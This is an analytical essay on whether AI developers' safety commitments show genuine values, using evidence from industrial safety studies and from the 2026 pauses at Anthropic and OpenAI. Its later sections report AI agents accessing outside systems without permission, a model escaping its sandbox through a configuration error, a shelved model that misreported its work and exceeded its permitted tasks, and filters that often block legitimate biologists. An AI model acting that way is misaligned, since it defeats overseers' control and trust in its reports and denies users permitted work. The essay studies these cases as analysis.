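Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, asked whether companies become more dangerous when they have less money to spend. They used a government survey of injuries from 2002 to 2009, with 43,721 yearly records from workplaces at 2,251 companies. When a company's debt rose by about 22% of its assets, its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year. They note that this difference is larger than existing estimates of how much an OSHA inspection that ends in a penalty reduces injuries.

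Debt could be correlated with injuries for reasons unrelated to safety spending, such as bad management that leads a company both to borrow too much and to injure its workers. Cohn and Wardlaw partly dealt with this by comparing each workplace with itself in other years. They also found that future debt didn't predict present injuries, which makes it less likely that the injuries were causing the debt. But they warn against treating the result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

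For better evidence, Cohn and Wardlaw used three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons that had little to do with safety. In 2004, for instance, the United States let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, a windfall for companies that had them. Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces affected by an event with similar ones that weren't, and compared how their injury rates changed.

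| Event | Workplaces affected | Estimated effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those of companies with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer injuries with more cash | The researchers had to estimate how much cash each company gained |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those of companies with a lot of debt about to fall due | 11.9% more injuries with less cash | The two groups differed, and their injury trends had already diverged |
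| Oil price swings, 2002–2009 | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | 8.4% fewer injuries with more cash | Only 150 workplaces and 19 companies |

These percentages describe a change in yearly cash flow worth about 15% of a company's assets, much more than the tax holiday or the credit crisis produced. The differences Cohn and Wardlaw observed in those two cases were only about 2% to 3%. When they compared workplaces only within the same industry, the tax holiday result also became statistically unclear in one of their two models. Still, a company's exposure to one event was almost unrelated to its exposure to the others, so the events are three separate tests, and all three results point in the same direction. Some other cause is unlikely to have produced that pattern.

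An older study by Filer and Golbe found the opposite, that companies with more debt had fewer OSHA violations. Cohn and Wardlaw answer that its sample was small and that it counted violations instead of injuries. A company short of money might cut spending on things an inspector doesn't check, such as the time supervisors spend watching a dangerous job. Its inspection record could then improve while its workers got hurt more often.

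Safety cuts made when cash is short are poor evidence of whether these companies valued safety. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a company about $99,000 in lost value, through higher wages, lost working time and so on, though they emphasise that the figure is rough. If it is approximately right, some of the safety work that companies cut would have paid for itself in time, but they may not have had the money to wait for the return. A company that cared about safety but had no spare cash might therefore have had to postpone work that an incentive-driven company with plenty of cash would have done.

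Michaels (2025), who ran OSHA from 2009 to early 2017, likewise calls business leaders' belief that safety and profit conflict "unfounded", but he has seen companies act on it. While at OSHA, he received several reports of failures in DuPont's safety systems. He watched the company cut costs and let its safety programme deteriorate as activist shareholders pressed for higher profits. This is one official's interpretation of one company, but it supports the earlier point that owners can limit how much a company will give up for safety.

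Lenders can impose a similar limit. Loan agreements usually include conditions called covenants, and when a company breaks one, its lenders gain more say over how it runs its business. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) links worse safety for ordinary employees to the resulting pressure to cut costs. A company's *V* can therefore fall even if nobody inside it has changed their mind, because its lenders now have more influence over its decisions.

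Safety sometimes improves under new owners. Another study described in UCLA Anderson Review found that workers were safer in the two years after private-equity firms took companies off the stock market. The companies no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, and their owners wanted a clean safety record to show future buyers. Both explanations involve incentives rather than a stronger safety culture.

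### When nobody is checking

Another way to test a company is to see what it does when checks lapse. American hospitals provide unusually good data because The Joint Commission, which accredits them, inspects each one unannounced for about a week every 18 to 36 months. A team led by Michael Barnett compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The data cover about 1.7 million admissions from 2008 to 2012 of patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

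In weeks when hospitals were being inspected, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. Patients in both periods had similar characteristics and reasons for being in hospital. After adjusting for the remaining differences between them, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. The effect was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the death rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93% during inspections.

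The overall estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points. It is also unclear what the staff did differently. The researchers found no significant change in infections or the other safety problems they measured, and Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny* reports that they want further analysis of which changes in behaviour lowered the death rate. One of them, Anupam Jena, suggests staff may have been more focused.

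If Jena is right, the result is compatible with doctors and nurses caring about patients even when no one is watching. Most of them probably care a great deal all year, but people who care also get tired and interrupted. So when an AI developer's testers work more carefully during an audit, an assessor should ask whether they had planned to do less once the auditors left, rather than assume that they were faking their concern.

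There are clearer signs of planning in air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits fine particles in the air, but to save money it lets many monitoring sites measure them only once every six days, on dates it publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate pollution around 1,193 of these sites, including on days when the monitors were off.

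The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution was above the annual legal standard, and it was about zero when that pollution was well below the standard. Zou also found no gap near sites that measured pollution every day. After a site with intermittent monitoring closed, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have run.

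Over 800 sites also measure hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule, but no legal limits apply to those measurements. Zou found no gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days around these sites. Monitoring seems to have made little difference unless a bad measurement could lead to a penalty.

The main weakness is that the satellite data don't show who was gaming the schedule. The penalties fall partly on state and local governments, which can lose federal money for roads. Zou found that local authorities were 10% more likely to issue air quality warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. He thinks local officials may have coordinated some of the reductions, since factories rarely know the previous month's readings. The gap therefore doesn't measure how factory owners behave when nobody is watching. *What's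 Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a way to detect local governments that skip measurements when they expect bad air.

Responsibility is much clearer in the Volkswagen case. The carmaker installed software in its diesel cars that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls up during them. On the road, the software turned the controls down, and the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. American regulators made the scheme public in 2015.

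Volkswagen's cars looked clean in official tests, so anyone who judged the company by those results would have found it reliable. The software was much better evidence because it specified in advance what the cars would do after the test. An AI developer's written procedures might contain similar evidence, such as an instruction to run a full set of safety tests only on models that a government institute has asked to see.

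### Why averages can't identify a safety culture

Most of these studies report an average effect, which doesn't show whether safety worsened at every company or only at a minority. Suppose 100 companies have equal injury rates until a bad quarter raises the average by 12%. The rate might have risen by 12% at every company, or it might have risen by 50% at 24 companies and stayed the same at the other 76.

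An average effect proves that when safety becomes slightly more costly, at least some companies provide less of it. That is a good reason to doubt claims that an entire industry would behave the same way without penalties. But it isn't evidence that a particular company lacks a safety culture, because that company might be one of the 76.

The 76 might not all have a safety culture. Some might have maintained safety because cutting it would have cost them more than it cost the others. Caskey and Ozel found several such differences. Among the companies that had narrowly made their forecasts, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states where employers paid high premiums for injury insurance. They were also lower at companies that relied heavily on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. These companies had a lower *g*, the extra profit from the less safe option, so their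 better records don't show that they had a higher *V*.

Unions are harder to classify as a source of safety culture or of incentives. At pressured companies, injury rates were more than 6% lower in workplaces where unions had a large presence. Union representatives may care deeply about safety, and they often negotiate and enforce safety rules. But if the directors follow those rules only to avoid a dispute, the company is responding to an incentive.

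Watson, who studies surprise inspections by OSHA, notes that some companies would rather risk a fine than bear the cost of complying. A company that complies while another takes that risk may have better values, or it may have newer machines that already meet the standard. To learn about culture, a researcher has to compare companies that would profit about equally from the unsafe option.

Cohn and Wardlaw found that injury rates vary more within industries than between them, so a workplace's industry doesn't fully explain how dangerous it is. But they sorted workplaces into only 48 broad industries, and two workplaces in the same industry can involve very different work. In the group under the most earnings pressure, 46.9% of workplaces still had a low injury rate, while 26.1% had a high one. Some of the low-injury workplaces may belong to companies that put safety ahead of meeting earnings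 forecasts, and others may be offices, where the work is less dangerous.

Ratings of a company's safety culture can also reflect outside pressure. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more stock analysts had fewer injuries. These companies also invested more in safety, were more likely to tie the chief executive's pay to it and received higher ratings for their safety culture. So attention from analysts may help workers even if the fear of missing an analyst's forecast harms them. But if a company is careful because analysts are watching, a high rating is weak evidence of how it would behave if they lost interest.

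In *Shades of Green* (2003), Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton tried to compare managers' attitudes more directly. They studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Stricter regulation had made the mills much cleaner and narrowed the differences in their performance, and most did more than the law required in some respects. Regulation didn't explain the remaining differences, which the researchers attributed partly to pressure from local communities and environmental activists, and partly to how managers thought about the environment. Some managers resented doing what the law demanded, while others looked for improvements it didn't require.

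This is the best evidence here that attitudes affect what companies do beyond the law's requirements, but it is far from conclusive. Fourteen mills are too few to reliably separate the effect of attitudes from that of money, equipment and angry neighbours. The researchers also judged attitudes largely from interviews, and a manager whose mill is already clean can easily sound enthusiastic about the environment. Even the keenest managers could spend only what their companies could afford. The study supports the claim that managers' attitudes explain some of what companies do beyond the law, but not that those attitudes would last if acting on them cost the company a lot of money.

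A single organisation's safety is also difficult to judge by its results. A workplace with 50 employees and an average injury rate has about two injuries a year. If it became 12% more dangerous, it would have one extra injury every four years, and nobody could distinguish that from bad luck. With the same increase, a company with 20,000 employees would have about 100 extra injuries a year, which would be much easier to notice. An AI developer is more like the small workplace, because it releases only a few models a year and might go a long time without a serious accident, however careless it was. An assessor would therefore have to look at how it made each decision.

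A better study would measure attitudes before the pressure arrives. For example, researchers could have questioned managers in 2006 and then checked, among companies with similar amounts of debt falling due, whether those that seemed most committed to safety had cut it least after the credit crisis. A sudden fall in investment could provide a similar test for AI developers if it hit several of them about equally hard and someone had already recorded how each one decided whether a model was safe to release.

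## Have AI developers kept costly written commitments?

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published promises about how they will handle a dangerous model, in most cases before they had one. Outsiders therefore have a record of what each company said it would do before doing it became expensive, which the industrial studies lacked.

Counting the promises kept and broken isn't enough, though. Suppose a developer called Larch promises in January to build safeguards before releasing any model that could help an amateur break into a hospital's network. The promise can turn out in four ways.

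| Outcome | What happens at Larch | What it shows about *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at a cost | A model crosses the line and Larch waits, although *g* is $150 million | At least $150 million |
| Kept at no cost | No model crosses the line, or a fine makes waiting the more profitable choice | Almost nothing |
| Broken | Larch releases the model at a *g* of $150 million | Below $150 million, unless it was a mistake |
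| Rewritten before it bound | In November, with a stronger model due in February, Larch drops the promise | Depends on the reason |

The last outcome matters most for the stability condition, which covers conflicts that haven't happened yet. Larch never faced the conflict in public because it removed the promise first. But it looked ahead to February and decided it didn't want to be bound, which is a clue to what it would have done.

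Counting kept and broken promises doesn't show whether a developer keeps the costly ones. Suppose Larch, a hypothetical developer, made ten promises. Six never came up, three cost very little to keep, and the tenth would have cost $500 million. If Larch drops the tenth before it comes due, it can truthfully claim that it has never broken a promise.

Changing a promise can also be the right thing to do. A hospital that promises to see every patient within an hour should change that promise if it finds doctors rushing their diagnoses to meet it. So an assessor has to ask whether the old promise protected people, and whether the company dropped it because keeping it would soon require sacrifices.

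### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy matched levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

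Anthropic kept part of this promise, at some cost, when it activated its third level of safeguards in May 2025. These safeguards include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says it could do this alone and at reasonable cost, so this shows only that its *V* was above a modest sum.

Anthropic also broke some smaller promises. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that in 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late and left some standard techniques out of other tests. It judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter deadline had led to rushed work. A company that merely found the deadline inconvenient could have given the same reason. But the lapses were small, and Anthropic reported them itself.

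A change in May 2025 looks more like the fourth outcome. The third level's security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders in the same month that it activated that level. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that people who want a weapon are more likely to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards than to get hold of a stolen copy. That may well be right, but Anthropic still relaxed the standard just as it was about to apply.

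The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund point out that the pledge was never unconditional and that Anthropic had already loosened it once in a footnote.

| Version | Anthropic could go ahead without the higher safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor racing towards an imminent catastrophe |
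| 2.0 (October 2024) | If a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Unless Anthropic has a clear lead, or all its close competitors can make a strong case that they have contained the risk |

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, so it had a weak case when it asked others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards for the higher levels looked impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research institute, says its strictest security standard is "currently not possible" and that meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought that would betray the spirit of the policy. It chose to restructure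 the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

That phrase nearly defines the fourth outcome, and at least one threshold was already near. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own harmful goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that requirement. However, Anthropic had already volunteered to write reports on sabotage risk from its strongest models, and it published one for this model the same day.

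The point about impossible safeguards is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't build them, and a company can always pause. If the safeguards are years away, the pause will be very long and *g* will be enormous, but the promise was meant for exactly that kind of conflict. To show that a long pause would have been wrong, and not just expensive, Anthropic needs its other argument, about competitors.

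### Would pausing alone make the world safer?

Anthropic argues that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, because several companies can build powerful AI. If one of them stopped to add safeguards and the rest carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its leading models, and with them some of its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

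Releasing a dangerous model could be safer than waiting and risking that a careless rival takes the lead, but this depends on the numbers. Suppose a careful developer has a dangerous model and needs a year to build safeguards. The chance of a disaster is 10% if a careless rival takes the lead and 4% if the careful developer keeps it. Releasing the model without safeguards adds two percentage points. If the developer releases it, the rival has a 20% chance of taking the lead, so the total risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% + 2%, or 7.2%. If the developer waits, the rival's chance of taking the lead rises to 60% and the total risk is 7.6%, so releasing is slightly safer. But if waiting raises the rival's chance to only 50%, the total risk is 7% and the developer should wait.

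Nobody can estimate a rival's chances to within ten percentage points, and the company making the estimate earns more if it concludes that it should release. That doesn't make the argument false, but it is a good reason to be suspicious of the company's judgment. Other developers can make the same argument, with Anthropic as the rival.

Some developers have left themselves room to change their commitments. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. In May 2026,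 OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind was vaguer. It wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It didn't specify there how many others would have to do so, or what it would announce if it decided not to adopt the protocols.

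Of these clauses, OpenAI's is the easiest for outsiders to check, though only in part. Anyone can see whether OpenAI has acknowledged an adjustment, but OpenAI judges whether the adjustment meaningfully increases the risk.

### Telling a reason from an excuse

A company that states its conditions in advance gives outsiders a way to tell whether it is sincere about the competitor argument. If Larch says in January that it will lower its safeguards only after a rival releases a comparable model without safeguards, people can check in June whether that has happened. If Larch first makes the argument in June, a week before its own launch, it is probably making an excuse.

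Version 3.0 does poorly on this test in one respect, because the competitor argument alone doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the pledge when it did. Anthropic concedes that no developer has yet had to pause while others pushed ahead. The earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, so it could have kept the pledge and waited to see whether that happened.

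Williams and Freund offer a better explanation. A company that has to pause whenever it declares a model dangerous has a reason not to declare it. If it can avoid the pause by showing that its model adds little to the risk rivals already pose, it has a reason to understate that addition. They think it is more honest to drop a promise the company probably wouldn't keep. This is a persuasive defence of the rewrite, but as evidence about *V* it counts against Anthropic, because the argument depends on the assumption that the company wouldn't have accepted the cost of a real pause.

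Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, still lets Anthropic argue that its models add little to the existing risk. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. These rules make it harder for an executive to quietly use the argument as an excuse, but everyone who enforces them is inside the company or close to it.

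Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a significant lead, it will delay until it has contained the risk or no longer has that lead. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. Waiting is likely to cost least in these situations, because a lead makes a delay easier to survive and a company whose rivals are all careful is less likely to lose customers to a reckless one. When a careless rival is close behind, *g* is likely to be highest, and the policy requires no delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't promise to. A lead is still worth a lot of money, so giving up most of one would be real evidence of a high *V*.

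Another way to test the company's sincerity is to see whether it accepts burdens that don't help careless rivals. If Larch gives way only because a rival would overtake it, Larch should welcome a law that slows everyone equally. In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's efforts to secure such laws lagged behind what its own argument required. That criticism has lost some of its force now that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed mandatory testing, speed limits on AI that improves itself and other measures to slow the leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These rules would bind both Anthropic and its competitors, so supporting them puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone would.

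### What the scorecards can and can't measure

Several groups have tried to check developers' promises more systematically. The most detailed attempt covers eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and labelling AI-generated images. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken word for word from the commitments. Each of the 16 companies scored one point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise.

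The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. The six highest scorers were the six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company could score zero and still have kept its promise. Wang and colleagues ignored news reports and leaks, so a company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would score zero. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons not to disclose its security measures. Some signatories mostly didn't develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The commitments were also vague, and it is hard to say what would count as failing to "empower trust and safety teams".

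Even a perfect score would reveal little about a company's motives, because many of the questions cover things it might do anyway, such as supporting AI education or paying outsiders to find bugs. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether a commitment changed what they did. Without that information, an observer can't tell whether keeping a promise required a company to give anything up.

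The Future of Life Institute's safety index covers more of a company's conduct but has the same limitation. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, a C+. Seven months later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The grade wasn't necessarily wrong, because the index compared companies' practices and disclosures at the time and didn't forecast which promises would last. The summer 2026 edition found that companies expanded their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. That finding is more useful here because it concerns what changed and when.

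The Midas Project, a watchdog group, directly tracks changes to developers' commitments. In May 2025, it noticed that xAI had broken a promise by missing its own deadline for publishing a finished safety framework, though keeping that promise would have taken fairly little effort. Two months earlier, it had noticed that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. A deleted page is weak evidence that a company has changed its conduct, but an assessor can use a record of such deletions to decide where to look, and can also find rewritten promises that a yearly score would miss.

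Promises like these are easy to rewrite because the company that makes them also decides what they mean. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including European law and American medical device rules, and rates developers' voluntary commitments the most weakly designed. The ratings are one person's judgement, but Anthropic's rules illustrate the problem. The chief executive and another officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The people who made the commitment can therefore cancel it together, so De Rooij's objection to Honest Tobacco applies here too.

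### Can Anthropic be trusted?

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, published a list of things Anthropic had done in the past year and asked what kind of company it was. Amodei answered at length. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces much of the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Calvin's list includes the rewritten policy, large deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He also objects that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker framework to satisfy the law, and that this framework contains nothing binding about models Anthropic uses internally. He cites a comment that "you can't do safety from second place" and a letter to Congress that blamed misconfiguration when Claude hacked outsiders, an explanation Anthropic later walked back. The last item is a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts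 of state AI law.

Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy changes gave Anthropic flexibility it needed. He agreed that the company could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He then listed choices that he said had cost Anthropic a great deal and made the world safer. These included supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, holding back a powerful model for several months, refusing to sell to companies controlled from China, and using filters so strict that they often block legitimate biologists.

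The filters are probably the best evidence on Amodei's list. Biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive, so Anthropic seems to lose business in a field it cares about. Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies also costs revenue, but it could please American officials. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each item. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

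Another of Amodei's arguments makes these sacrifices harder to interpret. He believes in a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and sometimes customers, so their rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He describes these effects as very strong. If he is right, responsible conduct often pays for itself over time, so he can't easily use Anthropic's caution to prove how much it would give up.

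Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company, but he adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for the others. Falling behind would therefore harm safety less than the competitor argument that "you can't do safety from second place" implies. Mowshowitz, who thinks even Anthropic's precautions are badly inadequate, argues that spreading them isn't worth speeding up the whole field. The two men disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is, and Anthropic's record of keeping promises can't settle that.

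In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, and in November he reported that the company had begun working with them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this an excellent commitment but says that developers, including OpenAI, are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because full access is expensive and they have trade secrets to protect. If so, Anthropic has kept the easier part of the promise. That is still more than a company interested only in appearances would need to do, since few outsiders can tell how much access an evaluator has.

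Anthropic has also met some goals that it never bound itself to. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October it completed an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. This counts in favour of version 3's approach of publishing ambitious goals without making them binding. But a company with paying customers had no obvious reason to resist this goal, so meeting it is better evidence of Anthropic's competence than of its willingness to lose money.

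Both sides have selected their examples, so the longer list isn't necessarily the stronger case. A fair comparison would take every promise that was about to hurt Anthropic's business and check what the company did next. The pledge to pause is the most important of these, and Anthropic gave it up. The strict filters are the best evidence that it keeps such promises, because it has kept them for more than a year while rivals cited them to win customers. Together, these cases suggest that Anthropic will accept a steady loss of sales for safety but won't promise to risk its place among the leading developers. That is a higher *V* than a purely incentive-driven company would have, but it offers little reassurance about the largest conflicts between safety and commercial interests.

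Those conflicts may now be harder for Anthropic's directors to resolve in favour of safety. The company's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the pressure to satisfy investors while keeping its safety values. Eleven days later, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. If the framework includes a promise to slow down, investors could estimate what it would cost them and press the board to rewrite it before it binds.

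## What do paused and shelved AI models reveal about motive?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons, and OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model. These decisions caused delays and cost money, so they look like good evidence that a company cares about safety. The evidence is stronger the less likely a company without that concern would have been to do the same.

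Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has a safety ethos strong enough to affect its decisions. The developer then pauses training after a public scandal. The observer would expect 90% of companies with the ethos to pause, but also 70% of companies without it, because customers, lawmakers and reporters are watching. Out of 100 companies like this one, 27 would have the ethos and pause, and 49 would pause without it. The observer's estimate should therefore rise from 30% to about 36% (27 out of 76).

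| What the company does | Chance with the ethos | Chance without it | New estimate, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses publicly after a scandal | 90% | 70% | 36% |
| Makes a costly pause that nobody outside would have noticed | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| Releases the model in a conflict case | 40% | 90% | 16% |

In this example, companies with the ethos make the hidden pause less often than the public one. The hidden pause is still much better evidence of the ethos, because companies without it hardly ever pause in secret. A release in a conflict case counts against a company but isn't conclusive, since a company that cares about safety may still find it too expensive to hold the model back.

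Companies also choose which decisions outsiders see, since a hidden pause usually becomes public only if the company reveals it. Suppose a developer has ten chances a year to make such a pause, and announces one if it has made any. A company with the ethos will almost certainly have one to announce, but a company that pauses only 10% of the time still has a 65% chance of pausing at least once. So an observer who hears about one pause and nothing about the other nine decisions should raise the estimated probability that the company has the ethos to only about 40%.

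### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing reached external computer systems without permission, and each company then paused part of its work. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the summer pauses. OpenAI paused again in September, for 11 days according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

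| What the company stopped | For how long | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | 18 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and its riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | 31 August |
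| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | 25 September |

The companies gave similar reasons. OpenAI said it wanted time to secure its training environments and monitor more of what its agents did. Anthropic said its tests had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when they needed several.

Even a company that cared nothing for outsiders could have had reasons to pause. The organisations whose systems its agents had entered might sue. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing developers to slow down in September. An agent that can break into a stranger's network might also attack its developer's, and Anthropic lists attacks on its own systems among the risks it now faces. Anthropic's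 shares began trading less than three months after it disclosed its pause, and investors would have wanted to know that another incident was unlikely.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied its August measures were simply a reaction to the July breach. If that is true, the breach explains less of the company's conduct, and the evidence is somewhat better than the 36% row suggests.

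Part of the slowdown did have a separate cause. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. The framework was older than the breach, so OpenAI was keeping an existing promise even though this delayed Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a leading developer has publicly slowed a model because of its hacking abilities.

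The cost was probably modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. That was only 27 days after the announcement, though outsiders don't know when it would otherwise have launched. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it gives no figure.

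OpenAI says that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot. This continuing expense may be better evidence of a genuine safety culture than the pause, because few outsiders would notice if OpenAI halved it. It isn't conclusive, since monitoring also protects OpenAI from its own agents.

The Tribune reports that OpenAI began the September pause after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. Accounts differ only on when the pause started. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI decided to halt hours after disclosing on 25 September that its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites. But OpenAI says it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start around 20 September. On that timeline, OpenAI paused before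 the public heard about the government websites, so public anger couldn't have caused the pause, although the company might still have wanted to prevent that anger.

OpenAI seems to have done real security work during the pause. It set teams of agents to attack its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. A company that wanted only the credit for pausing would have had little reason to look so hard. But the work was not complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

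The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. OpenAI may have waited to describe the exercise until a flaw in widely used software was fixed. After its August pause, it had announced the restart of its large run within four days. Still, outsiders who assumed that the September pause was continuing would have overestimated its length, and therefore how much OpenAI had given up.

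For these reasons, the pauses barely help distinguish a safety ethos from self-interest. Anthropic's pause is slightly better evidence in one respect, because the company didn't use it for publicity at the time. But its outside testers must have noticed that their tests had stopped, and Anthropic had already disclosed the incidents that made a pause look necessary. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic's training pause was also smaller than OpenAI's.

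### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

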